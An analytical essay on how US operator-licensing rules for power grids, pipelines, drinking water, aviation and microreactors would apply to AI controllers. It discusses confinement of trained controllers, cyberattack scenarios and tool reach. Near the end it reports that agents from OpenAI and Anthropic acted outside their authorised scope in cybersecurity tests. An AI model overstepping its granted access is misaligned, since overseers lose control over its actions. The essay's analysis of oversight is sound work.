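Grid organisations mostly describe AI as an adviser. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs the grid in most of Texas, describes machine-learning systems that give operators real-time recommendations to speed up their decisions. Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, a slide deck from a US national laboratory, presents an AI tool for interpreting alarms that runs on the control centre's own computers. Choi lists assisting operators among the roles for AI, but also automating processes to reduce repetitive tasks. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to "manage grid operations" as well as tools to support operators, and these roles are quite different under NERC's definition of a command.

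The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI tools for grid operators with Amazon Web Services, according to a laboratory announcement on the science news site AZoM. The tools combine machine learning with knowledge of physics, partly because language models produce false statements. They could help operators decide where to shut off power during a wildfire or how to keep it flowing during a hurricane. Todd Hay, a researcher at the laboratory, wants AI to sort the data so a human can make an informed decision. He also says "humans can't operate at the sheer speed at which data centers can operate".

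The demand from a data centre can change within tens of milliseconds, far less time than an operator needs to read a recommendation. An AI adviser can help operators prepare for such a change or recover from it, but only automatic equipment can respond while it is happening. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that NERC has seen large customers cut their demand, or swing it rapidly up and down, within seconds, which leaves system operators almost no room to respond. NERC addressed its voluntary guideline of May 2026 to the owners and equipment makers of these large loads as well as to grid companies.

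NERC's cybersecurity standards apply to the computers that monitor or control the grid. An opinion post on the industry site Energy Central points out that nearly all of these standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. A utility that wants to connect an AI to its control system therefore has to work out how rules about ordinary software apply to the AI.

### Pipelines: having operational authority

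US pipeline companies run their lines from control rooms through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that collects readings from along the pipeline and can send commands back. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), in Parts 192 and 195 of its regulations, defines a controller as a "qualified individual" who remotely monitors and controls safety-related operations through SCADA and has "operational authority and accountability" for the pipeline's remote functions.

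Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2009), the notice that announced the rule, recognises that controllers may operate equipment themselves or leave the action to others. PHMSA's *FAQs Control Room Management* (2018) applies this to a person who watches the screens and tells a technician in the field to turn a valve. The person in the control room is a controller. The technician is not, as PHMSA explains in its next answer, provided the job doesn't involve using the SCADA system. A manipulation test like the one for reactors would give the opposite result, because only the technician touches the valve. (The technician may still need to be qualified for that particular task.)

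Under PHMSA's interpretation, someone who watches a few alarm lights from a remote location and takes action when one comes on is not a controller, because they have no computer with a screen and a keyboard, mouse or touch control. This is true regardless of the pipeline's size or the danger of a wrong decision. The test is convenient for telling control rooms from minor alarm panels, but it is a poor guide to AI because a program reads its data through a network connection and does not need a screen.

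The pipeline company itself decides who is qualified. It can use written or oral examinations, a review of past work, or observation on the job or in simulations, according to the regulation as republished by CustomsMobile. An AI program that passed these tests would still not meet the definition of a controller, which requires an accountable individual.

Consider a pipeline carrying gasoline at 2 metres per second. An AI that watches for leaks notices that 1,000 cubic metres an hour are going in and only 960 are coming out. It could stop the pumps, close a valve, or do both. Shutting things off sounds safe, but closing a valve very quickly makes the moving fuel pile up behind it. The jump in pressure is

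$$\Delta P = \rho\,c\,\Delta v$$

where *ρ* is the density of the fuel, *c* is the speed at which a pressure wave travels through the pipe, and *Δv* is the speed that the fuel loses. With a density of 750 kilograms per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, the jump is 750 × 1,000 × 2 = 1,500,000 pascals. That is about 15 times atmospheric pressure, on top of whatever pressure the pipe already holds. It could turn a small leak into a large one.

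A controller who can stop the AI, or tell it to close the valve more slowly, still has operational authority, and fits the definition if they also have to answer for the result. If company policy forbids them from overriding the AI, they are accountable for decisions over which they have no authority. The company would then struggle to comply with the requirement to define a controller's "authority and responsibility to make decisions and take actions", as Louisiana's version of the rule, published by the legal website Justia, puts it, following the federal text. PHMSA also requires companies to define the roles and qualifications of anyone else who can overrule a controller's technical actions, so a company that gave an AI the final say would have to define the AI's role and qualifications.

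PHMSA allows some equipment to act on its own. Since 2022 it has required many new large pipelines to have valves that limit how much escapes after a rupture. The rule allows either valves that a controller closes remotely or valves that close automatically. Like automatic generation control, an automatic valve does a narrow job that people worked out in advance.

Bad advice to a controller can do as much damage as a bad command. In July 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and the company took more than 17 hours to find out. The National Transportation Safety Board found that controllers restarted the line twice during those hours, and that most of the oil escaped during the restarts. An analyst who interpreted the leak-detection software had wrongly attributed the alarms to pockets of vapour in the line. The analyst influenced the controllers' decisions but had no authority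 over the line. An AI that explains alarms would have the same role, and PHMSA's definition of a controller would not cover it.

The rules on managing pipeline control rooms address some of this risk without classifying the adviser. The current text on eCFR requires companies to check that SCADA displays match the equipment in the field whenever they add or move equipment. Companies must also test their communication plan for running the pipeline manually at least once a year. The checks would help expose an AI that had altered how a reading appears, and the yearly test gives companies a reason to keep people who can run the pipeline without the AI.

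However, these rules apply to companies that have a controller working in a control room. The Federal Register's *Control Room Management / Human Factors* defines a control room as an operations centre "staffed by personnel". If a company let an AI run a pipeline from a building with nobody in it, the building would not be a control room, and the company might claim that the management rules no longer applied. PHMSA would surely resist, but it would have to argue from the purpose of the rules against their wording. Other safety rules would remain in force.

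### Drinking water: making the decision

American states certify the people who run drinking-water systems. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets minimum standards for certification in its 1999 guidelines, and it can withhold part of a state's federal water funding if the state ignores them. Under the guidelines, operating personnel need a certificate if they make "process control/system integrity decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health". Each system must also have a certified operator in "responsible charge", meaning the person who makes the daily operating decisions that directly affect the water.

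The certification requirement applies to deciding on a change, not to adjusting the equipment. Suppose a plant treats 400 cubic metres of water an hour and adds 2 grams of chlorine to each cubic metre, or 800 grams an hour. A certified operator decides to raise the dose to 3 grams and asks a colleague to turn the pump up to 1,200 grams an hour. The colleague needs no certificate for this, even though it changes a whole town's drinking water, because the operator made the decision.

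Ordinary automation is easy to classify in the same way. If the flow of water falls to 300 cubic metres an hour, a simple controller slows the dosing pump to 900 grams an hour so that every cubic metre still gets 3 grams. This changes the pump's speed but not the decision about the dose. An AI that picks a new dose based on the temperature and quality of the river water is making the kind of decision that the guidelines reserve for certified people. This is true whether the AI drives the pump or sets a target for the controller, a distinction that causes much more trouble in a reactor.

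In February 2021, the target level for sodium hydroxide at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Plants use this caustic chemical to make water less acidic. An operator saw the change and reversed it. Officials first described the event as a hack, but a former city manager later said an employee had made a mistake. In either case, changing the target alone would have been enough to put 111 times the intended amount of the chemical into the water.

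When a certified operator accepts a dose that an AI recommends, the EPA's test at least focuses on who really made the decision, whereas a reactor inspector might check only that a licensed person pressed the button. But a decision leaves less evidence than a physical action, since a log can show that someone clicked Accept at 3:14 a.m. but not whether they thought about it.

The guidelines require a certified operator to be available on every operating shift. Depending on the system's size and complexity, "available" can mean reachable by telephone. This suits small towns, some of which share an operator, and it is reasonable where tanks of treated water give people hours to correct a mistake. The guidelines define an operating shift as a period when operator decisions affecting public health are necessary to run the system properly. If an AI made all the decisions at night, a company could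 argue that the night was not an operating shift and that nobody had to be available. This argument is weak because somebody has to decide what to do when the AI fails. It would be stronger for a system that could safely stop and wait until morning.

### Aviation: having authority over the flight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines operational control of a flight as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting or terminating" it. Under section 91.3 of its regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and is the final authority over it. "Directly" describes the pilot's responsibility, not a physical connection to the aircraft, so the pilot remains fully responsible even if an autopilot flies for eight hours.

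Some aviation rules restrict who may handle the controls, in addition to who has authority over the flight. The pilot in command of a private flight may let a passenger hold the controls, but the FAA allows only qualified people to do so on an airline flight. The stricter rule protects paying passengers, who have no say in who flies the plane.

Airlines also need flight dispatchers, who work on the ground and hold their own FAA certificate. A dispatcher checks the weather, route and fuel, and shares responsibility with the pilot for planning and releasing the flight. If either of them thinks the flight can't continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel it or change the plan. The nearest equivalent at a nuclear plant would be a licence for the planner who decides when the reactor should start and how much power it should produce.

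Pilots have been expected to follow advice from some software for decades. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft and issues advice to climb or descend. Pilots normally have to obey air traffic controllers, but the FAA lets them depart from a controller's clearance to follow this system. The system's advice can therefore take priority over a human's instruction, though the pilot keeps the final authority. Engineers have tested the system for this one narrow task.

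Suppose an airline uses an AI to route flights around thunderstorms. If the AI proposes a new route and the pilot and dispatcher accept it, they have exercised operational control with the AI's help. If the AI loads the route into the aircraft's flight computer and the aircraft turns, the pilot is still in command and can turn back. But if the AI releases flights for departure by itself, it is exercising authority over starting them, and the airline is breaking the rules on dispatch. This would be true even if a fully qualified pilot was flying every aircraft, so a test based only on who operates the controls would miss the violation.

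The idea of one pilot for each flight is hard to apply to drones. Under Part 107, the FAA's existing rules for small drones, a certified remote pilot is in command of each aircraft. Someone without a certificate may use the flight controls only if that pilot is directly supervising and can take over immediately. The pilot must normally keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time. A delivery company with hundreds of drones needs FAA waivers from these limits to operate.

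In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for flying drones beyond visual line of sight. An executive order two months earlier had called for a final rule within 240 days. The final rule may differ, but under the proposal no aircraft would have its own pilot in command. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of all the company's flights. Flight coordinators would watch the flights and intervene where necessary, and one coordinator could oversee several drones. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need an FAA pilot's certificate. The company would train them and make sure they were competent, and it would need its own permit or certificate.

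The proposal is realistic about who can do what. If a coordinator oversees 40 drones and each makes a small course correction every ten seconds, the drones make 240 corrections a minute, and it would be useless to pretend that the coordinator made them. But after a crash, a regulator would no longer have an individual pilot's certificate to suspend. It would have to act mainly against the company, and a large company may bear a penalty more easily than a pilot would bear losing a career. The proposal also suits drones better than reactors or airliners, because a small drone that fails can usually land without hurting anyone.

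### What each trigger covers

An authority or decision test is far easier to apply to an AI that changes a setpoint than a directness test is. But it is harder to enforce, because a company can formally give someone authority that they never use.

The broader tests also come with looser requirements. The NRC wants a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running, while a water operator may be at home beside a telephone. If US regulators applied the EPA's wide definition and kept the NRC's strict conditions, they might need a licensed person for half the software in a plant. (The EU's AI Act takes another approach and regulates certain AI safety components in critical infrastructure.)

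Most of these rules attach the credential to a human role, such as an operating position on the grid, a controller in a staffed control room, or an operator's shift at a water plant. A company that removes the role may also weaken the requirement, a problem that matters more for AI than for older automation. The reactor rules are less vulnerable because they require a licensed person to be present whatever the software does. The FAA's approach is also less vulnerable because an airline or drone company remains responsible for its flights.

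The table is based on the assumption that a regulator treats an AI's action the same way as a person's. None of the definitions clearly requires this.

| What triggers the credential | Who must hold it | AI actions it covers | AI actions it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating controls (reactors) | Reactor operator, with an NRC licence | Withdrawing a control rod | Recalibrating the power meters, filtering alarms |
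| Giving a command (power grid) | System operator, with a NERC certificate | Ordering a plant to change its output or hold it steady | Ranking the options from which an operator chooses |
| Having operational authority (pipelines) | Controller, whom the company has qualified | Stopping the pumps when nobody may overrule it, or sending a technician to close a valve | Wrongly explaining an alarm to a controller who is free to disagree |
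| Making a decision (drinking water) | Operator, with a state certificate | Choosing a chlorine dose, whoever or whatever adjusts the pump | Adjusting the pump to deliver a dose that an operator chose |
| Having authority over the whole operation (aviation) | Pilot and airline dispatcher, with FAA certificates; mainly the company under the proposed Part 108 | Releasing, diverting or ending a flight | Steering during a flight that a pilot commands |

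## Reactors that do not depend on operator action

Regulators of power grids, pipelines, water systems and airlines require credentials based on what a person does or decides. In its newest reactor rules, the NRC also considers whether the plant would stay safe if the operator did nothing. If it would, its operators still need licences, but much less demanding ones. Some companies hope to run such reactors with nobody on site, in which case an AI could do most of the operating.

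### Safe without help

A large reactor needs attention even after it shuts down. Shutdown stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to give off heat, which a day later is still about half a per cent of full power. In a plant that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 15 megawatts, so pumps have to keep running, and if they fail, an operator may have to start others. In a reactor that normally produces 3 megawatts of heat, it is only 15 kilowatts, about as much as six domestic ovens. Air flowing past the outside of the reactor could carry that away without pumps or people.

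Under Part 53, a self-reliant-mitigation facility is a plant that can handle accidents without human help. In outline, section 53.800 requires the company to show that the plant can keep radiation doses within the limits without any human action, and that its safety features would still work after credible human errors. At an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, a person has to act to contain an accident, for example by opening a valve.

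The NRC's proposed rule for microreactors, Part 57, uses the plainer terms "operator-dependent" and "operator-independent." Operators at an operator-dependent facility must act to keep the plant within a dose limit, while an operator-independent facility stays within the limit without their action. The limit is 1 rem at the site boundary, slightly more than the average American receives in a year and a half. The comparable accident dose for siting a large reactor under Part 50 is 25 rem.

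A reactor must meet the same 1 rem limit to qualify for Part 57, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. It may also contain at most 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium combined, whereas a large reactor's core holds around 80 to 100 tonnes. The NRC has not defined "microreactor", so any design that meets the criteria can use the rule. In Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, Jeremy Bowen, who heads the agency's Office of Advanced Reactors, compares the risk to that of today's research and test reactors.

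The deadline for the final rule was 23 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports two NRC notices published that day, one about designs the government had already authorised and one about a fuel facility in Tennessee. Neither was the final Part 57 rule, though the article may not cover everything the agency published. The final provisions on operators may differ from the proposal.

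A reactor can more easily stay safe without operator action than withstand any action an operator might take. An AI in charge of a reactor sends commands all day, so the reactor's safety without an operator is little evidence that it would be safe under the AI's control. Part 53's criteria do consider human error, but in Part 57 the NRC defines an operator-independent facility only by whether it needs an operator's action. Protection against wrong actions therefore has to come mainly from the entry criterion.

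The protection the entry criterion gives depends on how the company calculates the dose. One permitted method is the maximum hypothetical accident, in which analysts assume a release worse than any they expect. If they calculate 0.8 rem, and the assumed release is the worst possible, the dose would not exceed that figure whether a good operator or a bad AI ran the reactor. The other method is the maximum credible accident, which lets analysts leave out assumptions that are physically unrealistic or excessively conservative.

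Suppose the worst credible accident at a microreactor is a failed heat exchanger, which gives a dose of 0.4 rem. The same failure with the building's vents open would give 1.2 rem, but the analysts exclude that case because no trained operator would open the vents. If an AI later takes control of the vents, that reason no longer applies. The company would have to repeat the analysis before it could claim that the AI's worst mistake would give a dose under 1 rem.

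### A licence without an application

An operator-dependent facility needs individually licensed operators. An operator-independent facility may use generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs), who work under a general licence without applying to the NRC or receiving a personal licence document. Part 53 has a similar scheme. Under proposed Part 57, the two groups would compare as follows:

| | Individually licensed operator | GLRO |
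|---|---|---|
| Application | To the NRC, in the operator's own name | None, but the company reports its GLROs' names once a year |
| Training | The NRC approves the company's programme | The NRC inspects the company's programme but does not approve it |
| Examination | The company may give an NRC-approved examination, but the NRC decides who gets a licence | The company gives and marks the examination under a programme that the NRC has approved |
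| Health | A physician must examine the operator | No medical requirement |
| Removal | The NRC can revoke the licence | The NRC can bar the person from working under the general licence |

The company could use a partial simulator or the reactor itself instead of a full simulator, if it met the other requirements. Someone who qualified just after the annual report could work for almost a year before the NRC learned their name. The general licence would last as long as the person's job might require them to move the controls, even if they went years without having to.

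GLROs would still have much of a senior operator's authority, and could direct other GLROs and supervise changes to the core. Part 57 keeps the ban on unlicensed manipulation, so a company would be in breach if an unlicensed technician moved a control rod, even at a very safe microreactor. Whether a person needs a licence therefore still depends on directness, while the consequence test affects how hard the licence is to get.

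The NRC does not expect safety at these plants to depend on a GLRO's actions. But GLROs could authorise departures from a plant's licence conditions, as they can under Part 53, because nobody can foresee every emergency. Suppose wildfire ash clogs a reactor's air inlets, and the quickest remedy is to remove a panel that the licence requires to stay in place for security. A GLRO could authorise its removal. An AI might be able to open the panel if it were motorised, but it would have no authority to depart from the licence.

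This makes the lack of a medical requirement hard to defend. The NRC omits it because GLROs have no expected safety role, yet it relies on them in unexpected events, when a seriously ill person would be of little use. Some companies could also write their own programmes on drugs, alcohol and fatigue, outside the NRC's detailed rules. The NRC's explanation allows this if the reactor needs no operator action to keep the dose within 1 rem, "or" if no credible error by an operator or maintenance worker could push it past that limit. Read literally, the first condition is enough, even if an operator's mistake could cause a higher dose.

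The NRC could reply that 1 rem is a small dose, so an unfit GLRO could do little harm. That is a fair answer if the dose calculation is right. The agency also warns that groupthink can make people at a small plant worse at noticing a colleague's unfitness, and suggests that outsiders observe them by video.

### Running a reactor from somewhere else

Staffing costs explain much of the interest in remote and autonomous operation. Keeping one licensed person at the controls day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave and training. If each costs $200,000 a year, the position costs $1 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt plant running constantly produces 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, so the position adds about 11 cents per megawatt-hour. A 1-megawatt plant running constantly produces only 8,760 megawatt-hours, so the position adds about $114 per megawatt-hour. If one person could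 watch 20 such plants, that would fall to less than $6.

Radiant Industries is developing Kaleidos, a self-contained reactor that would generate 1 megawatt of electricity. The Vanguard USA reports that the Army has assessed a location for three of them at Fort Benning in Georgia.

*Proposed Part 57*, the NRC's summary of the rule, lists remote monitoring, remote operation and autonomous operation among the arrangements a company could include in its application. The NRC would extend its limits on working hours to people who operate or direct safety-significant equipment from a remote control station. In autonomous operation, a program makes the routine decisions, and the licensed person may have nothing to do for weeks. The NRC has also considered sites with no staff. If the fuel at such a site were more highly enriched than the fuel in today's reactors, the company would have to inventory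 it at least every six months instead of every twelve.

The same NRC rule that is meant to permit autonomous operation also bans unlicensed manipulation of the controls. If the ban covered programs, autonomous control of the rods would be illegal. The NRC therefore presumably regards the program either as outside the ban or as part of the controls. It may not have reached a settled view, since it asked the public for comments on remote and autonomous operation.

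Under Part 57, as under Part 53, the number of reactors one person may watch would depend on the company's approved staffing plan rather than a limit in the rule. The plan would be part of the plant's licence, so a company whose plan gave each GLRO five reactors would need a licence amendment to raise the number to 20.

### Whether the Act requires an operator

In explaining Part 57, the NRC states that the Atomic Energy Act requires it to license any individuals who manipulate a reactor's controls. The Act does not say that every reactor must have such a person. The requirement for an operator at the controls comes from the NRC's own regulations, which the agency can change. On this reading, if only a program can move a reactor's control rods, the reactor has no operator, and the Act does not require an operator's licence for it.

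In practice, somebody will usually need to use a control. Part 57, like Part 53, would require a way for licensed staff to shut the reactor down immediately. A shutdown button directly affects reactivity, so it is a control, and the person who presses it needs a licence. Somebody may also have to start the reactor after delivery and after each shutdown. A company could send a licensed crew to start it, and the crew could then leave. The company could do without licensed people altogether only if nobody could start or stop the reactor by hand, and people living nearby would probably object to that.

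The stronger objection to an operatorless reactor is that the NRC must be satisfied that a plant adequately protects the public, and it could reasonably refuse a licence to a plant that nobody could stop. Opponents could also argue that Congress assumed reactors would have operators, since section 107's instruction to license operators would be odd if a plant could have none. But Congress assumed many things about the reactors of 1954 without requiring them.

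The general licence for operators also raises the question of whether the Atomic Energy Act permits it. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, the NRC concluded that the Act does not authorise a general licence for a whole reactor. It reads the Act more flexibly for operators, because section 107 lets it choose the form of their licences. A critic could answer that the same section requires the NRC to issue licences to individuals, and that a generally licensed reactor operator (GLRO) never receives one.

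A court might have to decide. Since 2024, US courts have interpreted unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. People who comment on a proposed NRC rule can challenge the final version in a court of appeals, and attorneys general from nine states and the District of Columbia have commented on Part 57 (State Attorneys General, 2026).

The Act probably permits a reactor that only a program operates, but not one with controls that unlicensed people can use. Part 57 would be stricter. In its explanation, the NRC assumes that a GLRO or senior operator will always have oversight of the plant, even where no human action counts towards its safety.

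### The argument over lighter rules

The main argument for lighter rules is that regulation should be proportionate to risk. Mike King, the NRC's executive director of operations, says in Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era* that microreactors pose a much lower risk to the public and could go through a more streamlined process. Examiners who spend less time testing operators at a plant whose worst accident gives a dose of 1 rem have more time for plants where operators matter more.

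Developers also want to build many copies of one design. Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the existing rules were written for individually designed plants, but companies plan to make microreactors in factories and deploy them in fleets. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that "regulatory uncertainty is capital risk". The agency estimates that Part 57 as a whole would save industry and the NRC between $3.8 billion and $11.8 billion, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings.

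The lighter regime depends on the company's accident analysis. If the analysis understates the dose, the plant is more dangerous than the NRC believes, and its operators have also had less outside scrutiny. The NRC needs enough experienced people to catch such mistakes. FedScoop reports that Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the people who had left the agency were "the very senior, most experienced folks". In November, the NRC also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts.

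The Union of Concerned Scientists was among the sceptics of the NRC's October rule on reusing data from government reactor projects. Commenters on the rule worried about lower safety standards and a loss of independent oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added wording confirming that its standards had not changed. The dispute was not about operators, but the worry about independent review is more serious for Part 57, because an analysis that the NRC wrongly accepts would also reduce the requirements for the plant's staff.

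The 1 rem limit also applies to the dose one person could receive, however many people are exposed. Part 57 would allow reactors in population centres, and an accident that gave everyone nearby half a rem would meet the limit whether it affected 50 people in a remote village or 50,000 in a city.

### Two hundred reactors and one program

Suppose a company runs 200 microreactors of 5 megawatts each. In any year, each reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a software fault that shuts it down for a day. With *N* reactors and a probability *p* for each, the expected number of these shutdowns in a year is

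$$N p = 200 \times 0.001 = 0.2$$

On average, the company loses the same number of reactors whether they have separate programs or share one. If their faults are unrelated, it loses one reactor about every five years and almost never loses several together. If one program runs all 200 and any fault would affect them all, the company loses nothing in most years, but about once in 1,000 years it loses 1,000 megawatts at once, as much as a large nuclear plant produces.

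A consequence test based on radiation would not detect the difference, because every reactor shuts down safely. Losing power could still be serious for a remote community or a disaster relief camp with no other source. If one GLRO looks after 20 reactors and needs an hour to check and restart each, the last customer waits 20 hours. A village off the main grid would also fall outside NERC's reliability standards.

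A shared fault could increase the radiation dose too. Each of ten reactors on one site might give a person at the boundary a dose of 0.9 rem in its worst accident. Analysts can normally treat those accidents as separate, since a leak in one reactor does not cause a leak in the next. But if the same wrong command damages all ten, that person could receive 9 rem. The NRC's explanation describes the limit as applying to the reactor in some places and to the plant in others, and only a limit for the whole plant would cover this case.

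Equipment and human operators can share faults, just as AI systems can. Identical valves can have identical defects, and operators who learned from the same faulty procedure will make the same mistake. Part 57 encourages companies to use the same training and procedures across a fleet. Standardisation also has benefits, because 200 reactors gain 200 years of operating experience every year, and engineers can correct a fault everywhere once they find it.

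A software fault can spread faster than a hardware fault. A badly designed valve will probably fail at one plant first, which gives the others some warning, but a company can send a faulty update to every reactor in one night. It could reduce the risk by updating five reactors and waiting a month before updating the rest. A fault that appeared within the month would then take 25 megawatts offline instead of 1,000.

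### If an attacker controls the program

Cyberattacks are a harder test than ordinary faults of the idea that it doesn't matter who or what controls a reactor if the consequences are low. Faults are partly random, but an attacker can choose the most harmful command and send it at the worst time. Part 57 would require a cybersecurity programme based on consequences, so a computer's protection would depend on how much harm someone could do with it.

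Some reactors could withstand even a hostile controller. Take a reactor whose fuel consists of TRISO particles, tiny grains with ceramic coatings that hold in radioactive material up to about 1,600 °C. Suppose the fuel normally runs at 800 °C, and each degree of warming takes away 4 pcm of reactivity. If an attacker withdraws the control rods and adds *ρ* pcm, the fuel warms until the feedback cancels the addition:

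$$\Delta T = \frac{\rho}{4}$$

If the rods can add only 500 pcm in total, the fuel warms by 125 °C, to 925 °C, and its coatings remain intact. If they can add 4,000 pcm, the same formula gives a rise of 1,000 °C, to 1,800 °C, which is above the limit. These figures are illustrative, and a real analysis would also have to account for how fast the rods move and how the reactor loses heat. In the first reactor, the physical limits on the rods and the behaviour of the fuel provide confinement whatever program is running, so for radiation safety it doesn't matter much whether a licensed operator, an AI or an attacker controls the rods.

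The second reactor needs a protection system to shut it down before the fuel overheats. It might still be operator-independent because the shutdown is automatic, but its safety then depends on who can alter the protection system. If the AI can change that system's limits, or if both receive updates from the same server, an attacker who takes over the AI may also be able to disable the protection system.

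Remote operation gives an attacker another target, the communications link. The company has to decide what a reactor should do when it loses contact with its GLRO. If the reactor keeps running, the GLRO cannot shut it down. If it shuts down immediately, anyone who can cut a cable or jam a radio signal can black out the town. The company could let the reactor run at steady power for an hour before shutting down, which would give engineers time to repair a brief fault. But if an attacker blocked the links to all 200 reactors for more than an hour, the fleet would still lose 1,000 megawatts at once.

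## Why learned systems are hard to classify

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or trial and error, not from rules written by its designers. Even a small one may contain a million numbers that nobody chose individually, and often the only practical way to find out how it will respond to an input is to run it. With a PID controller, by contrast, an engineer can calculate from the formula how far a tank's valve will open for any error, including one the tank has never had.

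Like Belles and Muhlheim, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC distinguish automated systems from autonomous ones in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Autonomous systems can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. To decide whether an action needs a licence, a regulator has to know what the software does, what equipment it can affect, whether it has changed since it was approved, and who made the decision. These facts are all harder to establish for a learned system.

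### A purpose does not fix behaviour

*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained to move the control rods of a simulated pressurised-water reactor. Given a target power, the model produced a position, a time and a speed for each of the reactor's two groups of rods. The simulator carried out the command and calculated the resulting power. Nobody checked or altered the model's commands, so it had complete authority over the simulated rods, but it gave only one command in each run and could not correct it afterwards.

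After training on 100,000 simulated power changes, the model brought the power within 5 per cent of the target in 97.4 per cent of 2,000 test runs, and it was never more than 10 per cent out. A version trained on 1,000 examples came within 5 per cent in only 36.9 per cent of runs. A simple conventional rule with six settings, which the researchers tuned for comparison, did so in 75.8 per cent. They acknowledge that better conventional controllers exist.

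The model was built to control power, and few engineers would have predicted from that description where it would fail. It succeeded in every run that called for a power change of 10 per cent or more. Its failures came in small adjustments, where it succeeded 86 per cent of the time, and nearly all of them were in the 75 runs in which it moved both groups of rods at once. Every run began with the rods in the same position and the plant in a normal state. Lee and colleagues say that their results do not show how the model would perform with faulty sensors or worn equipment, or that it would be safe to deploy.

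Rare conditions also cause errors on real equipment. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), by Lim, Liu and colleagues at Texas A&M University, describes a rig with three connected fluid loops, four electric heaters and a dummy control rod, but no nuclear fuel. The researchers trained a neural network on about an hour of measurements to forecast the next ten seconds from the last 30 seconds of readings. The forecasts included the signals to the heaters, pumps and rod. The network did not control the rig in the reported tests, which compared its forecasts with the real signals. The forecast signals were off by 2.8 per cent on average. The largest errors came when the heater signal hit its limit, which happened in fewer than 2 per cent of the training examples.

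A company can also move a learned system to a place where it has never been tested. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of a vision program that detects fires in an auxiliary building. The company might be tempted to install it in a room full of safety equipment. Its purpose would be the same there, but it could miss fires if its training did not cover the conditions in that room.

This adds to the weaknesses of the designed-function test. For a trained controller, the designers' description records only what they hoped it would do.

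### Confinement

The best reply is that nobody needs to predict everything a trained controller will do if something else limits the damage. Bye suggests confining trained controllers in this way. CNSC, ONR and NRC similarly suggest that conventional systems should limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that people can trust the whole system instead of the AI component.

The tank from the opening example shows how this works, and why a limit on the output may not be enough. Its level is at 60 per cent, and its inlet valve is 45 per cent open, just enough to replace the water flowing out. A trained controller now runs the valve. Engineers place an ordinary limiter between the two, which never lets the valve go below 30 per cent or above 60. Suppose that for each point the valve is too far closed, the tank loses 0.1 points of level a minute. If the controller wrongly holds the valve at 30 per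 cent, the tank loses

$$0.1 \times (45 - 30) = 1.5 \text{ points a minute}$$

The pump that draws from the tank stops when the level reaches 40 per cent, which takes about 13 minutes, so the limiter has only slowed the mistake.

So the engineers add a device that returns control of the valve to the old PID controller if the level falls to 50 per cent or rises to 70. The trained controller can now move the level by ten points at most, plus any small change while the valve is moving back. The engineers know this without knowing how the trained controller works. If the plant later draws water faster, the tank will reach 50 per cent sooner, but the device will still act at that level.

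Engineers can limit the inputs in a similar way, by switching to the PID controller whenever a reading falls outside the range in the training data. This catches the obvious cases but misses a new combination of readings that are each within their usual range.

The limits that confine an AI to prevent harm also stop it from doing much good. An AI that may adjust a reactor's power by only half a per cent can't save much fuel. Some systems are also hard to confine because their output isn't a number. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe an AI that studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then trips (stops suddenly) more often. Some of those trips shut down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. The company could limit how many tasks the AI may drop, but it would need to know which tasks matter, and it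 was using the AI to find that out.

Confining a trained controller that has a fixed output helps with the legal problem as well as the engineering one. If a limiter keeps the controller close to a target that a licensed operator chose, the operator's instruction still determines most of the result, so the controller can count as part of the controls that the operator manipulates. This is much harder to argue without the limiter.

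### Reach

An agent's tools and permissions may give it more routes to the equipment than anybody drew on the design.

Suppose a nuclear plant gives an agent a tool that runs small data-analysis programs. The tool runs on a computer connected to the server that stores sensor readings, and someone once set up that connection to write as well as read. If the automatic controllers take their readings from the same server, they will move the control rods when a program overwrites a temperature. The designers listed the agent's function as "analysis", and the engineers who approved it saw no link to the reactor. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope during cybersecurity tests.

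The Texas A&M rig shows how little separates an adviser from an operator. Lim and colleagues connected it to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which received live readings and answered questions about them. Its authority was limited to advice, because its list of tools was empty. But the researchers' diagram of the system includes a dashed line for sending commands back to the rig, and they describe the software as ready for more tools. Somebody could turn the adviser into an operator by adding an entry to the list. (The researchers did keep the safety interlocks, which block dangerous actions, in a conventional controller.)

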